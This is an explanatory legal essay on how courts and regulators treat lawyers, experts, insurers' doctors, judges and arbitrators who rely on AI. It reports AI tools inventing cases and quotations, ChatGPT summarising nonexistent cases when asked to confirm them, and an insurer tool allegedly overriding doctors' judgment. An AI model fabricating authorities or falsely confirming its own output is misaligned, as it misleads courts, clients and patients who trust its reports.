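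The judge concluded by elimination that the lawyer had used AI uncritically. An official database only indexes real documents, so it could not have produced the fake rulings. A typing error might change a number but would not create a whole line of argument. And a lawyer was unlikely to risk being struck off for so small an advantage by inventing the rulings. This last step is the weakest, since the English judges treated deliberate invention as a serious possibility. But the result did not depend on it, because inventing the rulings would have been even worse misconduct.

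The judge also held that by 2026 it was common knowledge that language models tend to invent material, so no lawyer could plead ignorance. The court ordered payment of €14,103 to the other side, equal to its full legal costs, and €2,000 to the state. It did so under article 96 of the Code of Civil Procedure, which is aimed at the losing party, so a client may have to pay for the lawyer's carelessness and then try to recover the money.

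In the Sixth Circuit case *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer with a 40-year career and no disciplinary record, was appealing against a drug offender's sentence. A member of his staff uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw, which produced a first draft. Howe worked on the draft for six hours and cited no fake cases, but the judges became suspicious because he filed it under the name "CoCounsel Skill Results".

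The brief cited real authorities but included three fake quotations. It also said that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when that court had upheld the sentence. Howe promptly admitted everything. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities. It also ordered a new lawyer to write new briefs, which delayed his client's appeal.

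American courts agree on a lawyer's duty but punish breaches differently, as the law firm Kegler Brown notes in comparing *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been honest about using AI. A month later the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and made them pay the other side's legal fees and double costs, according to LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). Their briefs in *Whiting v. City of Athens* contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations. The court did not find that AI had produced them, and it did not need to, because lawyers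 must read a case before citing it, wherever the citation came from.

Fines have not stopped lawyers from filing material hallucinated by AI. The Fifth Circuit cited a database that had identified 239 such American cases by February 18, 2026. The court also observed that false quotations from real cases are now common, and they are harder to spot than invented cases.

### How much checking is enough?

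The duty requires a lawyer to compare the AI's output with a source the AI did not write. In *Ayinde*, the judges listed such sources, including the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. They doubted that careful prompting, such as telling the tool not to answer when it is unsure, does much to reduce the risk of error.

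Asking an AI system to confirm its own answer is no better. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first well-known American case, a lawyer was told to produce the cases he had cited. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them, and it did, although they did not exist. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the judges asked Google's AI search about a fictitious case that an immigration adviser had cited. When they reworded the question, the system named different panels of judges who had supposedly decided the case. Each answer was plausible because all of those judges had been sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

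The tribunal now requires a lawyer who applies for judicial review there to make this check and formally confirm that every authority cited exists, can be found from the citation, and supports the point for which it is cited. Howe's brief would have met the first two requirements but failed the third, because *Washington* went the other way. Only someone who had read the result of that case would have known this, and six hours of editing the draft did not reveal it.

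Courts disagree about whether such statements help. The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the text, but dropped the idea after commenters said that existing rules already required accuracy. Pacini (2026), in *Strumenti d'intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità professionale nell'attività forense*, similarly doubts that lawyers' use of AI necessarily calls for new legal categories. The tribunal's form also adds little to the duty, but it makes excuses harder. A lawyer who signs it and cites a fake case can ordinarily expect a referral to the regulator.

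Choosing a specialist tool may protect lawyers less than they hope. The Upper Tribunal directed its warnings mainly at "non-specialist" AI and praised specialist legal software used by trained professionals. CoCounsel is such software, but the Sixth Circuit warned that lawyers must know a tool's weaknesses even when it comes from a trusted legal publisher.

In *Using AI for Legal Tasks*, an essay from May 2026, the retired Florida judge Ralph Artigliere argues that a lawyer could check every citation and still leave the main judgments to the AI. The system may frame the issues so persuasively that the lawyer stops asking whether another framing would serve the client better. If Howe had corrected the three quotations and the account of *Washington*, his brief would have been accurate, but it might still have left out the best argument against the sentence. No citation check would have shown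 that omission.

A 2025 Italian law allows lawyers to use AI only as an aid and requires that their own intellectual work predominate. The Turin bar association (Ordine degli Avvocati di Torino) interprets this as allowing AI to draft a template for a standard demand letter, but not a complete, detailed legal opinion. The aim is sensible, but the distinction is hard to enforce. A lawyer who tests every step of an AI-drafted opinion may have exercised more judgment than one who reuses an old opinion and changes only the names.

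### When somebody else used the AI

Lawyers often sign work that others have prepared. The Upper Tribunal held that a supervisor who lets through fake citations from a junior's use of AI is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Supervisors must also warn their staff about the dangers of using non-specialist AI for research. In that case, a firm's senior solicitor had put his name to an application containing several false citations. He blamed a "part-time trainee lawyer", who turned out to be a very junior caseworker, according to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*.

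In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit applied much the same rule to support staff. It faulted Howe for relying on "staff" to supervise the AI-generated work instead of supervising it himself or having another lawyer do so.

A supervisor can also introduce the mistake. In the Northern District of Alabama's *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a lawyer at the firm Butler Snow drafted two motions and sent them to his supervisors. One of them, partner Matthew Reeves, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, against the firm's policy. The drafter corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He explained that he did not normally check citations his supervisors added. Reeves asked the court not to punish his colleagues for his error, but the judge reprimanded and disqualified both men, along with the partner who led their practice group.

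The judge released the firm and two other lawyers whose names were on the motions. The ABA Journal's *5 hallucinated cases lead federal judge to kick 3 Butler Snow lawyers* quotes her finding that Butler Snow had acted reasonably to prevent the misconduct. Since a firm can now share responsibility for a lawyer's breach, enforcing a policy on AI may protect the firm, but it will not protect the lawyer who signs.

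The law is less clear on how far lawyers must check co-counsel's work. The solicitor who instructed Ayinde's barrister had never routinely checked barristers' citations, and it had not occurred to him that one might cite cases that did not exist. The High Court referred him to his regulator mainly because he had done too little once the council's letter alerted him, and because it had doubts about how he had chosen such an inexperienced barrister. It found no fault with the paralegal, who had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases and followed her supervisor's instructions. The court's treatment of the solicitor resembles the rule for company directors, who may trust management until something should make them suspicious. But the first judge had said that the whole legal team was responsible for the accuracy of the grounds, and the law centre now checks every barrister's citations.

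In March 2025 a court in Florence imposed no sanction on a lawyer who did not know that a colleague working under him had used AI. The court also found no proof of harm. Not knowing about the AI use looks like a weaker defence after the Siracusa ruling, in which the court insisted that everyone knows the risk.

The judges in *Ayinde* had least sympathy for a solicitor in a second case they heard at the same time. He had relied on research by his own client, who was claiming £89.4 million from a bank. Eighteen of the 45 citations put before the court were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The judges called it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research, and they referred the solicitor to the regulator. They did not consider him in contempt, because contempt requires knowing that the material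 is false or having no honest belief that it is true, and he had plainly been fooled.

### Expert witnesses

An expert witness offers knowledge that the judge and jury lack, so they are less likely to notice the expert's mistakes. They have to trust the expert's methods and honesty, and one careless use of AI can destroy that trust.

*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) concerned a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration, which cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He explained that he had left himself notes to add citations, and that the model had apparently treated these notes as instructions.

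Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that Hancock had not meant to deceive, but she excluded his whole declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one. Hancock had signed under penalty of perjury, and she concluded that the fake sources had destroyed his credibility with the court. She found it ironic that an expert on AI and misinformation had made this mistake in a case about the dangers of AI.

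The state therefore lost all of Hancock's evidence, including the parts nobody had shown to be wrong. A lawyer's corrected brief can still persuade a judge, because she can read the cases herself. But an expert asks the judge to accept a personal opinion, and a corrected list of sources does not show whether the expert reached that opinion by reading them. Provinzino also suggested that a lawyer's duty of reasonable inquiry may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI.

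### Evidence from a machine without an expert

A party might try to avoid this problem by leaving out the expert. Suppose the warehouse company wants to show a jury the AI analysis that found its injured worker fit for full duties. If a doctor gave that opinion in a US federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would require the company to show that the opinion would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the worker. It is less clear that the same test would apply if a manager printed the analysis and introduced it as a document.

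Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap. It would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert witness and that would have to meet Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met the same four conditions. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

The proposal is not yet law. The federal judiciary published it in August 2025 and took public comments until February 16, 2026. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, and the Supreme Court must both approve it, and Congress then has a period in which it can object. The proposal could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

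Critics of the rule worry that by setting out when machine evidence can be admitted without an expert, it might encourage lawyers to do without one, which is the practice it is meant to control. The worker's lawyer can cross-examine a doctor about why the back injury did not matter, but not a printout. But the company would struggle to prove that the system's methods were reliable without calling somebody who understood them, so an expert might still have to testify in most disputed cases.

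### Doctors who refuse treatment for an insurer

Doctors employed by health insurers decide whether treatment another doctor recommended is medically necessary. Several American laws allow only clinicians to make that decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 1, 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI in the process, but the system may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

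Many older and disabled Americans receive their federal health benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, federal rules have required these plans to consider the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when deciding whether care is medically necessary. Before a plan refuses care as unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the decision. The government told plans in February 2024 that they may use an algorithm to assist with these decisions, but that they break the rules if they rely on its predictions from a larger dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances.

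California's wording is stricter than the federal rule's because it requires a clinician to make the decision. The federal rule requires a review, which a plan could more easily reduce to approving the software's output. Arizona has tried to prevent this with a law, in force since July 2026, that requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent medical judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

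None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. An insurer's doctor who opens the injured worker's file, looks at the AI analysis and refuses the operation within a minute may or may not have complied, depending on what the doctor considered.

### The Cigna and UnitedHealth lawsuits

Two lawsuits test whether insurers' doctors really make these decisions. The best-known numbers in both cases are allegations or press reports, not court findings.

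The case against Cigna followed an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum in March 2023. They reported that Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether the test or procedure on a claim was one the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that did not match went to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. According to internal records the reporters obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

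If those figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 decisions. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have been approving the system's sorting. Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx is simple code-matching software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures that patients have already had. That would make the denials less dangerous than refusing an operation in advance, but a patient who has to pay for a test still has an interest in whether a doctor considered the claim.

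Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue, including the argument that their health plans promised a decision by a medical director. The judge considered whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not whether the 1.2-second figure was true.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families allege that UnitedHealth used an AI tool called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing homes and rehabilitation centres. The tool estimates how long a patient will need such care. The families say UnitedHealth let these estimates override the judgment of patients' own doctors, and that it knew the tool had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

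The complaint derives the 90% figure from the share of denials reversed when patients appealed, and it says only about 0.2% of patients appeal. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the figure does not establish how often the tool was wrong overall. Still, it suggests that many bad denials may have gone unchallenged.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The judge let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, because the plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. That ruling, too, did not decide what UnitedHealth had done.

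In both cases, patients are relying largely on what their insurers promised them. Those promises could matter in states without laws like California's. But an insurer could rewrite its plan documents to promise less, except where a statute or regulation requires a clinician.

### Software that a doctor can check

A doctor treating a patient is freer to use AI than an insurer's doctor is. The US has no general rule on which parts of a diagnosis a doctor must work out unaided, and a harmed patient usually has to prove that the doctor was careless. Federal law instead regulates the software, and is more lenient if a doctor can check the software's reasoning.

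The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
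- It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It lets them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on it in deciding about a patient.

A program that recommends a blood thinner might qualify if it showed the doctor the patient's test results, the guideline it applied and any missing information. A program that finds tumours on scans would not qualify, however well it explained its results, because it analyses images.

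In its guidance on the fourth condition, the FDA asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it is based on and how well it performed in testing. The agency also reasons that a doctor in an emergency may not have time to review this information, so software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify.

The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a regulated device. In January 2026, the agency said it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This change is reasonable, because adding bad options to a good one does not help a doctor think, but a single answer is also easier to accept without checking.

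A larger gap in the test is that it requires the software to enable a doctor to review the basis for a recommendation, but doesn't require any doctor to do so. A developer can meet the condition by providing a clear explanation, even if users never open it. The exemption is therefore weak evidence that a particular doctor exercised judgment. Whether the doctor did so becomes an issue only if the patient is harmed and sues.

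### Why some breaches come to light and others do not

Lawyers are the least able to hide a failure to check. Their opponents have a strong reason to look up every case, judges have the same databases, and either can expose a fake citation in minutes. Courts can also ask who wrote a brief, whether they used AI and how they checked it. According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*, the court in *Whiting* held that such questions do not violate attorney-client privilege or the protection for lawyers' work product.

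An expert's opponent has the same incentive to check the work, but checking it is harder. Invented articles are easy to find, as Hancock's were. If an expert let an AI system choose the method or interpret the data, there would be less evidence of it, and the other side would usually need its own expert and a chance to cross-examine to discover it.

An insurer's doctor certifies that a refusal of care rests on a clinical judgment about one patient. The patient sees a letter, but not how long the doctor spent on the file or what the software recommended. Each letter may look proper, and a pattern of hasty reviews is visible only across thousands of decisions. In Cigna's case, exposing the pattern took leaked records. Regulators could routinely require insurers to report how long reviewers spend on each denial and how often they disagree with the software. An average of 1.2 seconds would be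 hard to defend, although a long review can also be careless.

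## How much of a judge's or arbitrator's work may an AI do?

Judges and arbitrators may use AI to help prepare a decision, but they must weigh the evidence and choose the outcome themselves. (An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties to a dispute appoint to decide it instead of a court.) Courts disagree most about using AI for research and drafting, which assist a decision but can also shape it. A judge does this work in private, so a party who suspects that software made the decision will usually struggle to prove it.

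### Why judging is personal

A constitution or statute gives judicial power to the people who hold a particular office, and they cannot delegate it. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025) starts from this principle, describing judicial authority as "vested solely in judicial officers, not in AI systems". Five American judges and a lawyer who teaches computer science wrote these guidelines, and the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, published them.

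The parties are also entitled to a hearing before the person who decides. Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, cites the maxim "he who decides must hear". The injured warehouse worker might convince a judge in court that they can't lift boxes, but that won't help if an AI system then decides the claim from the medical file. An AI system that only advises can cause a milder form of this problem. Dixon and colleagues point out that it may give the judge information or analysis that neither side has had a chance to answer.

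Judges must usually give reasons too. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, reasons show the parties whether the judge understood their arguments and help an appeal court find mistakes. Having to write them also makes the judge think the case through. An AI system could supply convincing reasons for a result the judge had reached on a hunch, without the parties ever knowing.

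The Commission, which advises on law reform in the Australian state of Victoria, quotes a prediction by Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, that within two years a language model given the law reports could approach or surpass an individual judge's predictive power. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses replies that a judge's job is to exercise judgment, which differs from predicting a result or simulating the text of a ruling. This is a better argument for a personal duty than the complaint that AI invents cases, because it would still apply to a system that never invented one.

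### What an arbitrator's assistant may do

Judges have long let clerks research the law and draft opinions. The most useful test of whether an AI system could do the same comes from *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002), a decision of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal.

Peter Reynolds, an attorney with about 40 years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over payment for a pharmaceutical benefits business. The parties agreed that he would have an assistant, Dario Milo, and later agreed to pay Milo 300 rand an hour. After losing, the sellers saw from the fee schedules that Milo had written the first draft of the award. They argued that the decision was really Milo's.

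The court held that an arbitrator may use an assistant but may not let the assistant decide. The question was whether Reynolds had "exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", and the evidence showed that he had. He had discussed the merits with Milo throughout and told him the result he intended before Milo began writing. He disagreed with parts of the draft and spent 15 hours considering and reworking it. The parties could also tell from the fees and the complexity of the case that Milo would do more than secretarial work.

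In the award, Reynolds wrongly thought the parties agreed that one condition for a payment was not in issue. Without that mistake, the sellers would presumably have received about 1.8 million rand in interest. The court still refused to set the award aside, because an honest mistake is not misconduct. An arbitrator can make a bad decision without having delegated any of it.

An arbitrator could use an AI system as Reynolds used Milo, by deciding the result, giving instructions and then rewriting the draft. But AI makes it tempting to ask for a draft before forming a view, and a judge who does so may receive twenty fluent pages in the employer's favour and then have to find reasons to disagree. An AI system also has only the material it is given, whereas Milo had sat through the hearing. It may also invent a supporting case when it cannot find one, which a clerk would normally admit.

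Judges also choose and supervise their own clerks, whereas an AI system comes from a company whose design choices the judge may be unable to examine. The Commission worries that this could give technology companies undue influence over courts. The comparison with clerks is a good guide to what the judge must still do, but it can make an AI's help seem safer than it is.

### An award that rested on invented authorities

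In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court issued the first publicly reported ruling to annul an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning. A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim because the contract allowed 90 days to submit a dispute and the provider's association had waited almost three years.

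A Canadian court annulled an arbitral award in which every legal authority was fictitious. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) lists the fictitious authorities as a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award. The court did not need expert evidence to conclude that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had probably used AI and had improperly delegated his decision-making authority. It ordered the parties to appoint a new arbitrator.

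Jeanniot told the journal Global Arbitration Review a different story. He said he had written the award himself, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, the AI system did not choose the outcome, and "delegation" is a poor description of his mistake. A stronger reason for annulling the award is that the fake authorities were the only legal support for its reasoning. The court accepted that an award might stand if the arbitrator's use of AI had been minimal or peripheral.

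The claimants had also argued that the 90-day limit was illegal, because Quebec law does not let contracts change the time limits for bringing a claim. The court rejected this argument, since it may not annul an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Jeanniot's award would therefore have stood even if he had completely misunderstood the law, provided the misunderstanding was his own. This fits *Total Support*, because people who choose an arbitrator accept that person's judgment, including its mistakes.

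### *FJL v TGO*

Three months later a similar problem arose in the High Court of South Africa, in *FJL v TGO* (2026). A wealthy divorced father had stopped paying his two children's private school fees and wanted to move them to a public school. An acting judge, a lawyer sitting temporarily, ordered that the children stay where they were. He later ruled that this order should take effect while the father tried to appeal, and the father challenged that second ruling before three judges in Johannesburg.

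Lawyers for both sides agreed that the ruling contained 11 errors. Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations joined passages from different judgments. The acting judge cited a nonexistent case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. The mother's lawyer had not supplied any of the incorrect references.

Judges Wright and Mahosi dismissed the father's appeal because the order was right, and declined to discuss AI. Judge Ingrid Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She thought AI was the most plausible explanation, at least for the fictitious case, but did not find that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet had a chance to explain himself, and she considered it improper to ask him in private.

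Opperman based her analysis on section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives people the right to have a court decide their legal disputes in a fair public hearing. She would have found a breach of that right if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine". She also objected to the invented authorities, because it is essential to law that other people can find and check it.

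Citing fake cases and delegating a decision are separate failings, because a judge may cite a fake case after deciding honestly, or hand over an entire decision to a system that cites only real ones. Opperman addressed the fake citations by considering the application afresh, using genuine authorities. She upheld the order because the father had created the crisis and moving the children would harm them. She also sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate the acting judge.

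Opperman's remarks about AI do not bind later courts, because neither of the other judges joined her, but they are still influential. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) calls her judgment the leading discussion in the common-law world of judges delegating decisions to AI. Dario Milo, who also drafted Reynolds's award, expects courts to set aside awards by arbitrators who effectively let an AI tool decide.

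### What happens when a judge breaks the duty

The father lost his appeal despite the errors, but in India he would probably have won a new hearing. Four weeks earlier, the Supreme Court of India had decided *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), in which a company tribunal had relied on six authorities to open insolvency proceedings. Three of the citations led to no case, and the other three came with paragraphs that did not appear in the real judgments. The bank said its lawyers had not cited them. An appeal tribunal had then repeated the list without noticing the errors.

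The Supreme Court held that a ruling based on such fake material is "no decision in the eyes of the law". A court must set the ruling aside if even "an iota" of fake material entered the process, whether or not that material affected the result. The judges sent the case back without saying who should win.

India's rule is a strong deterrent, but it can be hard on the winning party. In *FJL*, a fresh hearing would have prolonged the uncertainty over the children's schooling, even though all three judges thought the order was right. South Africa's approach gave the family a reliable answer quickly. That approach works when an appeal court can decide the matter from the documents. If the original judge had to decide which of two witnesses to believe, a new hearing is safer because the appeal judges have not seen either of them.

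Suing the judge for damages will rarely work. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (August 12, 2026), the federal court in Nevada permanently dismissed T. Matthew Phillips's claim that a state judge, Mari Parlade, had delegated "100%" of her decision-making to AI. According to the opinion, quoted in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made* (Berman, 2026), judges are immune unless their act was not judicial or they clearly had no jurisdiction. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned Phillips's own case before Parlade, and he cited no authority to show that she lacked jurisdiction.

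Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the allegation that Parlade used AI. The court also did not approve of judges outsourcing their rulings. Its test for immunity depends on the kind of act the judge performed, regardless of how the judge arrived at it. Immunity lets judges decide without fearing a lawsuit from every losing party, but it means that a party whose case was actually decided by a machine would have to appeal or complain to a disciplinary body.

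A party to an arbitration can have even fewer options. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a consumer who had lost to Valve, which runs the games store Steam, claimed that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to the website International Arbitration, the last brief arrived on December 23, 2024, and the arbitrator issued a 29-page award 15 days later, when he was allegedly due to leave on a trip to the Galapagos. The speed is suspicious, but an experienced arbitrator could write 29 pages in that time.

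No court ruled on the allegation. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that a federal court in California dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake was below the $75,000 that federal courts require in disputes between citizens of different states.

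In England, a party challenging an award must generally show that an irregularity caused "substantial injustice", meaning that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion without it. Mayer Brown notes that a challenge could fail if fabricated citations made no difference to the outcome. A party who paid for an arbitrator's own judgment may therefore have no remedy if the arbitrator used an AI's judgment instead and it was correct.

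The larger difficulty is proving that a judge or arbitrator delegated the decision to AI. The suspicions in Quebec, Johannesburg and Mumbai all began with citations to authorities that did not exist. As AI systems invent fewer cases, a judge who delegates the whole decision will leave less evidence than one who carelessly adds an AI-generated footnote. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies in England and Wales, does not generally oblige judges to describe their preparatory work. Disclosure rules would help. The Victorian Law Reform Commission reports that Colombia requires judges to reveal whether and how they used AI in a decision, while New Zealand does not require disclosure of chatbot use.

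### Risk scores and *State v. Loomis*

Well before chatbots arrived, courts had to decide how far software may influence a judge. The usual starting point is *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including attempting to flee a traffic officer.

The judge who sentenced Loomis received scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending from an interview and the person's criminal record. The scores put Loomis at high risk. The judge mentioned this in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the program's accuracy because its maker kept the method secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him individually.

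The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. A judge may consider them alongside other factors, but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The scores also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include a warning to judges about the scores' limits, including the secret method and concerns that such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.

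The distinction between informing a sentence and determining it is hard to apply, because a score is useful to a judge only if it sometimes changes the sentence. When a score tips a close case from probation to prison, it has determined the result, whatever else the judge mentions. The judge who sentenced Loomis said the sentence would have been the same without the scores, but nobody can test that. The requirement of independent reasons is more useful, because an appeal court can ignore the score and ask whether the remaining reasons justify the sentence.

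The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, which left the compromise in place. Dixon and colleagues take a similar position. They do not rule out AI tools for decisions about pretrial release or sentencing, but urge "great caution" and stress the need to know how developers trained the tool and tested it for validity, reliability and bias.

### Where court guidance draws the line

Dixon and colleagues take one of the more permissive positions. They accept AI for drafting routine administrative orders, and for legal research if developers trained the tool on a comprehensive collection of reputable authorities. They also suggest using it to check whether the parties have misstated the law or left out an important authority. A similar check might have alerted the Indian appeal tribunal to the six false precedents.

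The English guidance allows AI summaries of long documents, but judges must always read the documents themselves. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that the judge cannot verify independently. Its assessment that public chatbots do not produce convincing legal reasoning dates from October 2025 and may become outdated, but the duty to read the documents does not depend on how good the software is.

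New South Wales is much stricter. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, judges there may not use generative AI to formulate reasons, analyse evidence or even proofread a judgment. The Commission recommends that Victoria prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but allow "supportive uses". Everyone it consulted agreed with the prohibition, which is easy to accept because it leaves open which uses count as supportive.

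Suppose the insurer's doctor never examined the warehouse worker and admits this under cross-examination, but an AI summary of the hearing omits the admission. A judge who relies on the summary may believe the doctor, even without asking the system whose evidence was better. The English requirement to read the underlying material is therefore a sensible condition for allowing summaries.

India's courts have not settled on one approach. On June 3, 2026, the Supreme Court's AI Committee released draft regulations for all courts, according to Chambers and Partners. The draft makes AI "strictly subservient to human judgment", but IndiaLaw notes that it also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly. DSCI's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* says the draft would ban "black box" systems wherever they may affect personal liberty or legal rights. The ban would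 presumably cover a program like COMPAS, whose method Loomis could not examine.

The draft would take effect in each High Court's area only when that court's chief justice chose a date. Some High Courts already have their own rules. Gujarat's policy of April 2026 allows AI for research assistance (Prasad, *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, 2026), but forbids judges to use it for reasoning, for drafting orders or judgments, or in considering bail and sentences (ThePrint, *Gujarat HC bars AI use in decision-making, judgment drafting*, 2026). The Punjab and Haryana High Court has told its judicial officers not to use AI even for legal research, News Arena India reports.

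The table sorts a judge's main tasks by how these rules treat them.

| Task | Who allows AI to help | Who restricts or forbids it | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal research | Dixon and colleagues, with a suitable tool; Gujarat | England advises against research the judge cannot verify; Punjab and Haryana forbids it | Disputed |
| Summarising documents | Dixon and colleagues; England, if the judge also reads the documents | New South Wales, where the summary forms part of analysing evidence | Mostly permitted |
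| Drafting | Dixon and colleagues, for routine orders | New South Wales, for reasons; Gujarat, for orders and judgments | Disputed |
| Deciding which witness to believe | None | New South Wales and Gujarat forbid AI assessment of evidence | Forbidden where rules address it |
| Choosing the outcome | None | All of them | Forbidden |

Of the tasks a judge might give an AI, drafting probably deserves the most attention. A judge who writes a judgment rejecting a worker's evidence may discover while writing it that the reasons do not hold up. An order that only moves a hearing from Monday to Tuesday does not raise this concern, because it contains no reasoning worth protecting. A ban on AI proofreading seems excessive, provided that the judge checks each correction and the system keeps the draft confidential.

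### Can the parties agree to an AI arbitrator?

An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so the parties can also agree to give an AI system a larger role. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes that need no witnesses. As Milo describes it, the system summarises each party's submissions, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. The system then drafts an award, which a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises.

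This procedure answers part of the objection about being heard. In an ordinary arbitration, a builder may not find out that the arbitrator misunderstood a central argument until the award is issued. Here the builder can correct the misunderstanding before anyone decides. Because the procedure is limited to cases without witnesses, the software also doesn't have to assess who is telling the truth.

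In *Total Support*, the court wrote that an arbitrator must perform the role alone "unless the parties agree otherwise", but also that an assistant may "in no circumstances" take over the decision. These statements are compatible if the second concerns an arbitrator whom the parties have chosen to decide. The parties may choose a different decision-maker, but the arbitrator may not make that choice for them. If they consent in advance, there is therefore no improper delegation. An arbitrator who had already let an AI system decide would need the parties' informed agreement to accept the result.

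Some legal systems limit what the parties can agree to. French law allows only a natural person to act as an arbitrator, and Mayer Brown expects that a French court could annul an award if AI had effectively replaced the person who signed it. The American scheme includes a human arbitrator, but that would not help much in France if the arbitrator approved every draft without reading it. Two companies might still agree by ordinary contract to pay whatever sum an AI system calculated, much as businesses agree to a price formula. They could enforce that contract, but they probably would not have an arbitral award.

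The agreement also has to be specific. Reynolds could let Milo write a draft because the parties had agreed to pay for substantial help in a complex case. An arbitrator could not safely treat permission for "administrative support" as permission for an AI to draft the award. Mayer Brown advises parties to discuss AI at the start of each dispute, because a clause in the original contract may be years out of date.

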